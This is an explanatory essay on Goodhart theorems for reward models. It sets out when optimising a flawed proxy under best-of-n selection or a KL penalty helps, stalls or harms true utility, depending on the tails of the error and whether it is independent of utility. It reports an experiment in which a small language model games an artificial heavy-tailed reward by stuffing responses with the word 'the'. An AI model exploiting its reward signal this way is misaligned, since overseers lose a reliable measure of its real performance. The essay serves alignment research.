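# Goodhart theorems as safety conditions, and whether those conditions can be checked for reward models

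## What a Goodhart theorem says and the two ways to read it

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term broadly, for cases where someone optimizes a metric so far that further optimization has no effect or does harm. For example, citation counts track good science fairly well until scientists start writing papers to be cited.

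A Goodhart theorem is a mathematical version of Goodhart's law. It uses assumptions about a measure and a goal to derive what strong optimization of the measure does to the goal. Depending on the assumptions, optimization can leave the goal no better off, make it worse, or keep improving it without limit. These results matter for artificial intelligence because developers train language models against a learned measure of quality, which is always somewhat wrong.

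### The proxy and its error

Most of the theorems use one simple model:

$$U = V + X$$

V is true utility, the thing one wants more of. U is the proxy, the measure that someone optimizes in its place. X is the error, U − V. If an answer is worth 3 and the proxy gives it 5, the error is 2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the same model as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure and G is the goal.

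The equation holds by definition, since X is U minus V. The assumptions are about how X is distributed, which depends on the source of random outputs. For a language model, that source is usually the reference policy, the model before optimization. Each output has a true utility and an error, and the two have a joint distribution across many outputs. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) concede that singling out the error may be artificial, and that it may be more natural to describe the world as pairs of U and V.

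### How a reward model is trained and optimized

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard method. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single score, and fits the scores to the annotators' choices. The usual fit assumes that annotators prefer the first response to the second with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Under this assumption, annotators prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88% of the time. Only differences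 between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged.

The simplest way to optimize against the finished reward model is best-of-n: draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. A three-response example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is small enough to work through by hand. The reference policy produces response A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious feature that C has in abundance, and its scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On ordinary samples the proxy looks informative, because A beats B on both counts and C hardly ever turns up. Yet C, the worst response, has the top score. Best-of-n on these numbers gives:

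| n | Average proxy score | Average true quality | KL divergence from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 3.10 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. True quality rises at first, while selection mostly swaps B for A, then falls as C appears in more of the batches.

The last column measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the original ones. For an optimized distribution P and a reference distribution Q,

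$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the distance is measured in nats. A policy that always gave response A would be log(1/0.49), or 0.71 nats, from the reference policy, and one that always gave C would be log(1/0.02), or 3.91 nats, away. The distance grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. If C were a million times rarer, a policy that always gave it would be 17.7 nats away. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of log(n) − (n−1)/n for any reward model, which is 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 3.62 at n = 100. The values in the table are below both limits.

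Reinforcement learning changes the model's own weights instead of filtering its outputs. Since the reward model is imperfect, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_0$, and look for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The number β sets how strongly the KL penalty discourages moving away from the original probabilities. The exact solution, given by Liu and colleagues, multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example, β = 0.05 gives an average true quality of 0.86, better than any row of the table. At β = 0.005 the penalty is too weak to keep C's probability low, and average true quality falls to 0.55. So a KL penalty can work, but in the theorems, whether it works in general depends on two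 properties of the error: how often it takes extreme values and how it relates to true utility.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers extreme values, here large positive errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy-tailed distribution, which is that $e^{tx}\bar F(x)$ goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0, where $\bar F(x)$ is the probability that the error exceeds x. This means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. In a light-tailed distribution, it falls at least exponentially, and some theorems require it to fall faster than exponentially.

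Light and heavy tails differ in how likely a draw beyond some point is to be at least one unit further out. For a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, fewer than 1% of draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are at least 5 above it. For an exponential distribution with $\bar F(x) = e^{-x}$, the share that gets one unit further is 37% from any starting point. For a heavy-tailed power law with $\bar F(x) = 1/x^2$, the share rises as the starting point moves out. Of the draws beyond 4, 64% are also beyond 5, and of those beyond 100, 98% are also beyond 101.

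This matters for optimization because a high proxy score can come from true utility, from error, or from both. Suppose true utility V and error X are both standard normal, and an output has a proxy score of U = 10. An even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 0 and 10, because one value of 10 is much rarer than two values of 5. Thomas and Kwa contrast this with a heavy-tailed case in which both densities are proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, and the split of 0 and 10 is 3.7 times as likely as the even one. In the heavy-tailed case, a very high score usually comes mostly from utility or mostly from error, and if error has the heavier tail, it comes mostly from error.

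### Independence

Error is independent of true utility if its distribution is the same at every level of true utility. A grader who adds or subtracts 2 points on a coin toss, whatever the essay, makes errors that are independent of quality. If the grader is instead off by 1 point on weak essays and 3 on strong ones, with the coin still deciding the direction, independence fails, even though the average error is zero for both kinds of essay. Independence also fails in the three-response example, where the errors of A, B and C are −0.28, −0.12 and +0.24, because the error rises as true utility falls.

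In the discussion under their post, Thomas and Kwa explain why they start by assuming that error and utility are independent. A plan's rating can rise because of features that make the plan better, such as a solution to a real technical problem, or features that don't, such as sophisticated vocabulary and an optimistic tone. If the two kinds of feature vary separately, error and utility are roughly independent. Thomas and Kwa call this assumption reasonable for a toy model but probably false in practice, partly because more ambitious plans are likely to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate.

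### What "catastrophic" means here

Thomas and Kwa call Goodhart "catastrophic" when, in the limit of strong optimization, expected true utility is "as bad as if we hadn't conditioned at all", where conditioning means keeping only outputs whose proxy score passes a threshold. The term is meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning name for a network losing one skill completely while learning another, and does not refer to a global disaster. Under independence, selecting for a high U can never push expected V below its starting value, so no worse outcome is possible. This can still be a serious failure, because a language model that is no better aligned after training than before it may be unfit to release.

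Other writers use "catastrophe" for worse outcomes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set the threshold for catastrophe no higher than the value of an uninformed policy, such as a randomly initialized network that does nothing useful and nothing terrible. Any outcome below that threshold is worse than never having switched the system on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang avoid the word in their main classification, calling Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. In the last row of the table above, true quality drops from 0.74 to 0.47, which is harm in the strong sense and worse than catastrophic Goodhart.

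### The conditional reading and the forecast reading

A Goodhart theorem has the form "if the error has these properties, optimization has this result". One reading, the conditional one, treats it as a list of what must hold for optimization to be safe. The clearest statement of this reading is near the end of Thomas and Kwa's post, in advice for anyone whose alignment plan has one system generate proposals and another evaluate them. They need (a) grounds for thinking that the evaluator makes only light-tailed errors, (b) an argument that feedback training differs in some important way from simply selecting the outputs that evaluators rate highly, or (c) a "story for why non-independence works in your favor". On (b), one of the two writes in the discussion that people should assume by default that training does about as well as selection. On (c), the post suggests that dependence might help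 because some very good outputs are also easy to evaluate, such as formal proofs, which a computer can check. Although the post presents the three as alternatives, (a) is not enough without some view about (c), because the theorem behind (a) assumes independence as well as light tails.

On the forecast reading, the theorems are evidence that optimization will fail. Maier, Maier and David (2025) give the fullest version in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that developers cannot express what they really want mathematically, and so cannot know the distribution of the error. The favorable theorems require the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. Maier and colleagues judge this condition "unlikely to hold" for a general-purpose system, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They call strong Goodhart a "plausible default" and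 conclude that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimize. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly suggest that the strong law "may apply to essentially any algorithm" deployed in a complex environment that the algorithm itself changes. Both forecasts add to the mathematics a belief about what real errors are like, and the two readings differ largely over who has to support that belief.

The same people can use a theorem in both ways. Kwa's follow-up post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), has sections headed "Goodhart is not inevitable" and "Goodhart seems preventable". In a reply to a reader on the same page, one of the people who worked on the proofs expects error to be heavy-tailed by default, and heavier-tailed than utility. Kwa and colleagues found the reward models they tested consistent with light tails, but warned that future sources of reward may not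 be.

### From a theorem to a check

To rely on a favorable theorem for a particular reward model, one must first identify the theorem's full condition: what tail the error must have, under which distribution of outputs, whether independence is also required, and which optimization method the proof covers. A result about selecting outputs above a threshold does not automatically apply to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

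Nobody can check the condition in its original form. It concerns X, and computing X requires knowing V, the true utility that the proxy was built to replace. It also describes a limit of unlimited optimization that no real training run reaches. A testable version has to replace V with a stand-in, such as a stronger scorer or a correctness check, and specify a finite range of scores.

If the check clearly shows that the condition fails, the developer has reason to optimize less or change the reward. An inconclusive result is harder to act on, because a sample too small to contain the rare outputs that matter can look light-tailed. In the three-response example, a developer who drew 30 samples would have a better than even chance of never seeing C. The developer could then change the set-up so that safety no longer depends on the doubtful condition. Kwa's post suggests trying either to keep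 the reward within fixed bounds or to replace the KL penalty with a cap on how much more likely any single action may become.

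## Which error tails the theorems allow

Kwa and colleagues prove six theorems relating the tail of the error to what optimization can achieve. Theorems 1 to 4 concern policies whose KL divergence from a reference policy is limited, as in RLHF. Theorems 5 and 6 concern selection, which keeps only outputs whose proxy score passes a threshold. In both cases, a heavy enough tail allows failure, and a light enough tail guarantees success if the error is also independent of true utility. Some tails fall between these two conditions, so ruling out the condition for failure does not guarantee success.

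### Unlimited reward for almost no KL divergence

Theorem 1 applies to any quantity with a heavy-tailed distribution Q and a finite mean. However high the target M and however small the budget ε, some distribution P has a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

To construct P, the proof shifts Q so that its mean is zero and chooses a threshold t and a constant c. It then multiplies all the probabilities above t by one factor, so that they add up to c/t, and all those below t by another, so that the total is still one. This raises the mean by the probability moved, $c/t - \bar F(t)$, times the distance between the average values above and below t. That distance is greater than t, so the mean rises by at least $c - t\bar F(t)$. In any distribution with a finite mean, $t\bar F(t)$ goes to zero as t grows, so in the limit the mean rises by at least c.

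The cost of this change is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} + \left(1-\frac{c}{t}\right)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}.$$

The second term vanishes as $t$ grows. The first is at most $(c/t)\log(1/\bar F(t))$ once $t > c$. By definition, a heavy tail $\bar F(t)$ eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$, so $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ eventually drops below $at$, and the first term drops below $ac$. Since $a$ can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence goes to zero while the gain stays at $c$ or more. With an exponential tail, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, the same construction would give a KL divergence of about $c$ nats no matter how large $t$ became.

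A Pareto error, a power law, with $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ for t ≥ 1, for example, has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Under the reference policy, the error exceeds 10,000 in one output in a trillion. Errors beyond 10,000 average 15,000, so raising their probability to 1 in 1,000 adds about 15 to the mean, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. The last column below gives the most that the mean of a normal error could rise for the same KL divergence, in standard deviations.

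| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | Gain in mean error | KL divergence (nats) | Most a normal error could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 15 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 0.00004 | 0.009 |

From the first row to the last, the gain grows tenfold and the cost falls by a factor of about 500.

Theorem 2 shows that light tails rule this out. If a quantity is light-tailed under Q, a limit on the KL divergence also limits how far its mean can rise, and the possible rise shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. One way to see this is a standard inequality. For any λ > 0 at which the average of $e^{\lambda V}$ under Q is finite,

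$$\mathbb{E}_P[V] \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{\lambda V}]}{\lambda}.$$

For a standard normal V, the best choice of λ makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which gives the last column of the table.

Suppose true utility is light-tailed and the error's tail is heavy enough to make the proxy heavy-tailed. Together, the two theorems show that some policies then get enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, and that such small divergence can barely improve true utility. If V is standard normal, the policy in the first row of the table can improve it by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and the policy in the last row by at most 0.009.

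Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which choose one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time instead of picking a whole response from a list. It assumes that each chosen token is appended to the text, with no outside randomness, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Under those assumptions, a model can produce any distribution over finished responses by giving each next token the probability it has in that distribution, given the text so far. The KL divergence between two policies is also the same whether it is measured over whole responses or summed over tokens. The theorem does not cover a model acting in an environment that responds randomly, because the model cannot control the probabilities of those responses.

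None of these three theorems needs independence. Theorems 1 and 3 require a heavy tail and a finite mean, while Theorem 2 requires a light tail.

### Whether training would find such a policy

Theorems 1 to 3 prove that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the first row of the table, the outputs that produce the gain make up one in a trillion of the reference policy's outputs. A training run that sampled a hundred million responses would probably never sample one, and could reach them only if reward rose gradually along some path to them.

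The theorems also don't determine where training with an ordinary KL penalty would settle. With a heavy-tailed proxy, $\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ has no maximum for any β, since some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues describe these low-KL policies as one family among many that score highly. They think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true utility could grow too.

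The results are more pessimistic for two variants. In one, the developer maximizes a bounded function of the expected reward, minus the KL penalty. Once the reward is high enough that the bounded function can barely increase, only reducing the penalty can improve the objective, so every near-optimal policy is close to the reference policy and has about the same true utility. In the other, the developer caps the KL divergence or adjusts the penalty to hold it near a target. Theorem 2 then limits true utility, and an argument about incentives in a toy model suggests, but does not prove, that it would end up near its starting value. In the toy model, policies vary in the quality of their ordinary responses, how often they produce a response with a huge error, and how large that error is. Making the errors more extreme increases KL divergence, which must be offset by making them rarer or letting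 quality fall back. When most of the reward already comes from errors, letting quality fall loses less reward.

They also built a case in which training does go wrong. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model's score stood in for true utility, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a response contained the word "the". The KL penalty adjusted itself toward a fixed target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. They point out that clipping the reward would have prevented this. The artificial error was also easy to exploit, because the model could increase it gradually by adding more uses of "the". Training might not find a reward model's extreme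 errors this way if they occur only on a few isolated strings.

### Three errors under selection

Theorems 5 and 6 use selection, keeping only outputs with U ≥ t. This fully determines the distribution of the remaining outputs, so there is less doubt about what the optimizer finds.

An output with true utility v passes the threshold if its error is at least t − v. When error is independent of utility, this happens with probability $\bar F_X(t-v)$, so selection weights the original density of V at v by that factor. Each extra unit of true utility lowers the required error by one unit, and the result depends on how much this raises the probability of passing.

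An output with V = 1 passes a threshold of 10 if its error is above 9, while an output with V = 0 needs an error above 10. If the error is standard normal, the better output is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. If the error is exponential with rate 1, so that $\bar F(x) = e^{-x}$, it is 2.7 times as likely. If the error follows the power law from the previous example, it is only 1.4 times as likely. At a threshold of 100, the ratio is more than 10⁴³ for the normal error, still 2.7 for the exponential error, and 1.03 for the power law. Raising the threshold therefore increases the advantage of higher true utility under normal error, leaves it unchanged under exponential error, and nearly eliminates it under power-law error.

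If V is standard normal, its expected value among the selected outputs is:

| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50.01 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With normal error, V and X have the same distribution, so each makes up half the score on average and V grows like t/2. A normal error with larger variance would slow this growth but not stop it. If the error had four times the variance of V, V would grow like t/5.

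With exponential error, selection at any threshold multiplies the density of V by $e^v$, which turns a normal distribution with mean 0 into one with mean 1. With power-law error, the mean of V falls roughly like 3/t as the threshold t rises. At t = 3 the mean is still higher than with exponential error, so mild selection would not reveal which error is worse in the limit.

### The conditions for success and failure under selection

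Theorem 6 covers the normal case and many others. It requires X and V to be independent, V to have a finite mean and no upper bound, and

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\bar F_X(t+1)}{\bar F_X(t)} = 0.$$

Expected true utility then goes to infinity as the threshold t rises. The condition on the error means that errors above t + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t. So for any level c, outputs with V above c + 1 become overwhelmingly more likely to pass than outputs with V below c, and the share of passing outputs with V below c goes to zero. Since this holds for every c, expected V eventually exceeds every level. True utility may have any tail, light or heavy, as long as its mean is finite.

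This requirement is slightly stronger than requiring the tail to fall faster than every exponential. An error that took only the values 0, 10, 20 and so on would fail it even if the probabilities fell very fast, because the tail would be flat between those values and $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ would equal 1 there. The proof still works with any other fixed step in place of 1, so errors with evenly spaced values need not be a problem.

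Theorem 5 covers the power-law case. It also assumes independence and a V with a finite mean, and it adds two conditions on the tails. First, the error must be subexponential, meaning that the chance that two independent draws of the error add up to more than x, divided by the chance that a single draw exceeds x, approaches 2 as x grows. A very large sum then almost always comes from one very large draw, which could be either of the two. This condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and power laws and lognormal distributions (whose logarithms are normal) satisfy it. Second, the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t, meaning that $t^p\,\bar F_V(t)/\bar F_X(t)$ goes to zero for some p > 1. Under these conditions, expected true utility returns to its value before selection.

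The proof sorts the selected outputs by their true utility V. Those with ordinary values of V need an error X close to t, where the error's tail is so flat that small differences in V hardly affect the chance of being selected. Their average V is therefore almost what it was before selection. Outputs in which V and X are both moderately large are too rare to matter, because one extreme value is more likely than two moderate ones. The second tail condition makes outputs with V near t too rare to matter as well. Outputs with very low V need an even larger error and contribute nothing in the limit.

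Exponential error meets the conditions of neither theorem. The ratio in Theorem 6 stays at 1/e, or 0.37, instead of going to zero, and the ratio in Theorem 5 is 1 + x, which goes to infinity instead of 2. An exponential distribution is light-tailed by the standard definition. Showing that a reward model's error is not heavy-tailed therefore rules out Theorem 5 but does not establish that Theorem 6 applies, so true utility may still stop improving.

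How much this matters depends on the size of the error. For a standard normal V and an exponential error with rate λ, and so an average of 1/λ, true utility levels off at λ standard deviations above the mean. That ceiling is 1 standard deviation if the average error is 1, and 10 if it is 0.1, which is far beyond what any realistic amount of selection would reach.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with independent V and X. V had a standard deviation of 2 and X usually had a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in ordinary scores came from true utility. They raised n to 65,536 and repeated each selection 100 times. With normal error, V rose throughout. They also paired each of three heavy-tailed errors, one lognormal and two from Student's t-distribution (a bell curve with power-law tails), with each of two distributions for V. In five of the six combinations, V peaked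 when n was around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, where both V and X had power-law tails, V peaked only near the largest n. With a Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, V never rose noticeably above zero. A best-of-n test that stopped at 64 would have missed the decline in all six combinations.

### Light tails under a KL penalty

Theorem 4 is the counterpart of Theorem 6 for RLHF. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{U/\beta}$, and since U = V + X, this factor is $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. If V and X are independent, the policy therefore changes the distribution of V exactly as it would without error. If V starts as a standard normal, for example, its mean becomes 1/β. As the developer weakens the penalty by lowering β toward zero, true utility grows without limit.

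As printed, the theorem requires X and V to be light-tailed, V to be unbounded, and U to have a continuous distribution. It also needs independence, which Kwa and colleagues list in their discussion but omit from the statement, and a stricter meaning of "light-tailed". Multiplying by $e^{U/\beta}$ produces a probability distribution only if the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ is finite, which holds for every β, however small, only if the tails fall faster than every exponential.

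For example, if the error is exponential with rate 1, the average is finite only when β is above 1, so no optimal policy exists when β is 1 or less. As β falls toward 1, the expected error goes to infinity, but the expected value of a standard normal V rises only to 1, the same ceiling as under selection.

### Whether top scores still track true utility

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also study selection with independent error, but they mainly track the correlation between the proxy and true utility among the top fraction α of outputs by proxy score. Higher scores still indicate better outputs within this group if and only if the correlation is positive. They work this out for particular distributions in Theorems 1 to 5.

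In their Theorem 2, V and X are both normal, and the correlation goes to zero slowly, like one over the square root of log(1/α). If the two have equal variance and one keeps the best-scoring millionth of outputs, the correlation falls from 0.71 before selection to about 0.19 among the outputs kept. The average true utility of those outputs is still 3.5 standard deviations above the original mean, and it keeps rising with stricter selection. A correlation that goes to zero is therefore compatible with the success that Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues guarantees.

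Theorem 1 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang combines exponential error of rate λ with a V that is uniform between 0 and 1. Once the threshold passes 1, every selected output is expected to exceed it by 1/λ, whatever its true utility. The correlation is then exactly zero, and expected V stays at

$$\frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda}} - \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

This plateau is the weak form of Goodhart's law. For λ = 10 it is 0.90 and begins when one selects the top 10% of outputs. Selecting the top 1% or the top 0.01% gives the same value.

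Their Theorem 3 keeps the uniform V and gives the error a power-law density proportional to $x^{-\beta}$, where β is now an exponent, above 3 and different from 4. The correlation between V and score among top scorers becomes negative, because when a power-law error must be larger to reach the threshold, it also exceeds the threshold by more on average. With β = 5 and a threshold of 10, a selected output with V = 0 exceeds the threshold by 3.3 on average, and one with V = 1 by 3.0, so the worse outputs tend to score higher. As selection gets stricter, expected V rises, then drops back to 0.5, its value before any selection.

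This is the strong form of Goodhart, although the harm is only a fall from the peak, because with independent error expected V never drops below its starting value. Strong Goodhart in this theorem therefore has the same end point as catastrophic Goodhart in Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues.

Theorem 4 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that the correlation between proxy and utility among the selected outputs can turn negative even for a very accurate proxy. They let the error shrink toward zero, so that the overall correlation approaches 1, and select a fraction of outputs that shrinks in proportion. The correlation among the selected outputs then approaches −1/3 when β = 5, and gets as low as −1/2 when β is near 4. From results like this they derive a rough rule that selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation. For a correlation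 of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%.

The rule is cautious, because the selected outputs are still excellent when the negative correlation appears. In the theorem's setting, their expected V approaches 1, the best possible value, as the error shrinks. The negative correlation is a sign that further selection will eventually lower V.

They could not prove a result for lognormal error with a uniform V. In their numerical calculations, expected V sometimes rose, fell, and rose again to a higher level than before. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues implies that the second rise cannot last. Expected V must return to 0.5 in the limit, because lognormal error is subexponential and a bounded V has no tail. Someone who measured only as far as the second rise would wrongly conclude that stronger optimization keeps increasing V.

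### When both tails are heavy

Heavy-tailed error does not always cause Goodhart failure, because true utility may be heavy-tailed too. In Theorem 5 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, both have power-law tails, and the result depends on which tail is thicker and by how much.

If true utility V has a thicker tail than the error, very high scores come almost entirely from V. Among top scorers, the correlation between score and V approaches 1, and expected V grows in proportion to the score threshold.

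If the error X has a thicker tail than true utility V, the effect of selection on expected V depends on how much thicker it is. Suppose $\bar F_X(t) = t^{-3}$ and $\bar F_V(t) = t^{-3.5}$. At a threshold of $t = 10{,}000$, true utility is responsible for only about 1 high score in 100, but V averages 14,000 in those cases. This raises the average V over all selected outputs to about 140, compared with 1.4 before selection. The average grows roughly as the square root of $t$, even though a typical selected output is no better than an ordinary one. If instead $\bar F_V(t) = t^{-4.5}$, true utility is responsible for about one high score in a million at the same threshold, and expected V is 1.30, almost the same as the 1.29 before selection.

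The outcome depends on whether the tail exponents differ by more than one. This is why Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues requires the tail of V to be lighter than the error's tail by more than a factor of t. Outputs selected mainly because of their V have a V of about t, so their share of the selected outputs must fall faster than 1/t for their effect on the average to vanish.

The correlation changes sign at the same line. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that it is negative whenever the error has the thicker tail, but their proof that a constant in the formula is positive covers only exponents that differ by more than one. With exponents of 3 and 3.5, the constant is negative, so the correlation is positive.

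So when a reward model's error has a heavy tail, knowing that tail is not enough to tell whether the model meets the safety conditions. One would also need to know the tail of true utility, which is at least as hard to observe.

### The theorems side by side

In the table, "starting value" means expected true utility under the reference distribution.

| Theorem | Conditions on the tails | Independence | Conclusion |
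|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 1 and 3 | Proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean; for 3, reward depends only on the finished text | Not needed | Some policy has proxy reward as high as one likes and KL divergence as low as one likes |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2 | The quantity in question is light-tailed | Not needed | Limited KL divergence limits its mean, and any gain vanishes as KL divergence goes to zero |
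| Kwa and colleagues, 4 | Tails of V and X fall faster than every exponential; V is unbounded; U is continuous | Needed | The optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens |
| Kwa and colleagues, 5 | X is subexponential; the tail of V is lighter by more than a factor of t; V has a finite mean | Needed | Under selection, true utility returns to its starting value |
| Kwa and colleagues, 6 | $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ goes to zero; V is unbounded with a finite mean | Needed | Under selection, true utility grows without limit |
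| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 1 | V is uniform; X is exponential | Assumed | True utility reaches a plateau; correlation among top scorers is zero |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2 | V and X are normal | Assumed | Correlation fades slowly to zero while true utility keeps growing |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 3 and 4 | V is uniform; X follows a power law | Assumed | Correlation among top scorers turns negative; true utility peaks, then returns to its starting value |
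| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 5 | V and X follow power laws | Assumed | If V has the thicker tail, or X's is thicker by less than one power, true utility grows without limit; if X's is thicker by more than one power, it returns to its starting value |

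## What the theorems need from independence

Light tails alone do not make optimization safe. Suppose true utility V is standard normal and the error is X = −2V. The proxy is then U = V + X = −V, which ranks outputs backwards. All three quantities are normal, so every tail falls faster than any exponential. Yet an output passes the threshold U ≥ t only if V ≤ −t, and at t = 10 the selected outputs have an average V of −10.1. A KL penalty does not help, because the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{-V/\beta}$, which moves the mean of V to −1/β. As the developer lowers β to weaken the penalty, this mean falls without limit.

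This example meets every printed condition of Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, yet V falls instead of growing, so the theorem also needs error to be independent of utility. Their proof uses independence without stating it, in the step where outputs with above-median proxy scores have at least average true utility. That is always true under independence, because a higher V then makes a high score more likely. In the example, X = −2V, so outputs with above-median scores have below-average true utility.

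### What independence does in the proofs

Selection and the KL-optimal policy both change how common each level of true utility is. Selection at threshold t multiplies the density of V at v by

$$\Pr(X \ge t - v \mid V = v),$$

and the KL-optimal policy multiplies it by

$$e^{v/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{X/\beta} \mid V = v\right].$$

In the second formula, the factor $e^{v/\beta}$ always favors better outputs. The other factor measures how much the proxy's errors raise the scores of outputs at level v, with large positive errors counting most. Under independence, this factor is the same at every v, so it doesn't change the advantage of better outputs. Without independence, it can increase, cancel or reverse that advantage. For example, when X = −2V, it equals $e^{-2v/\beta}$ and reverses the advantage.

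Comparing a few proxy scores with true quality would reveal a proxy that ranks outputs backwards. The more worrying proxies look reasonable on ordinary outputs.

### Error that averages zero at every level of utility

Independence can't be replaced by the weaker condition that the error is unbiased, meaning that it averages zero at every level of true utility. This condition does rule out X = −2V, where the average error at V = 3 is −6. But Kwa and colleagues warn that "intuitively obvious ways to weaken" independence "result in the statement being false", and they give a counterexample in a footnote. In it, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of V.

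For a threshold t above 1, an output passes if it has V ≥ t and no error, or if V is between −1 and 1 and the error is at least t − V. The probability of the first case shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$. The probability of the second shrinks only like $e^{-(t-1)^2/8}$, because the error has a standard deviation of 2. At t = 10, about 8 outputs in 10²⁴ pass because V is at least 10, and about 4 in 10 million pass because of error. Almost all the selected outputs therefore have V between −1 and 1.

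Within that interval, an output with V = v passes with a probability roughly proportional to $e^{-(t-v)^2/8}$. Expanding the square gives

$$-\frac{(t-v)^2}{8} = -\frac{t^2}{8} + \frac{tv}{4} - \frac{v^2}{8}.$$

The first term is the same for every output, and the last does not depend on t. The middle term multiplies the density of V by $e^{tv/4}$, which gives higher values of V more relative weight as t rises. At t = 100, an output with V = 1 is more than 60 billion times as likely to pass as one with V = 0. The selected outputs therefore concentrate near the upper end of the interval, and expected V approaches 1.

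With normal error the limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues give it. Zero would be right if selection left the distribution of V inside the interval unchanged, as it would in the limit with a power-law error. Because V ends above its starting value of 0, this is not catastrophic Goodhart as they define it. They are still right that V stays bounded even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed. The KL-optimal policy has the same limit, because the errors multiply the probability of outputs inside the interval by an extra $e^{2/\beta^2}$.

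The table compares this case with an independent error that has variance 4 at every level of V.

| Threshold t | Expected V, error at every level of V | Expected V, error only when V is between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 4.05 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 20.01 | 0.96 |

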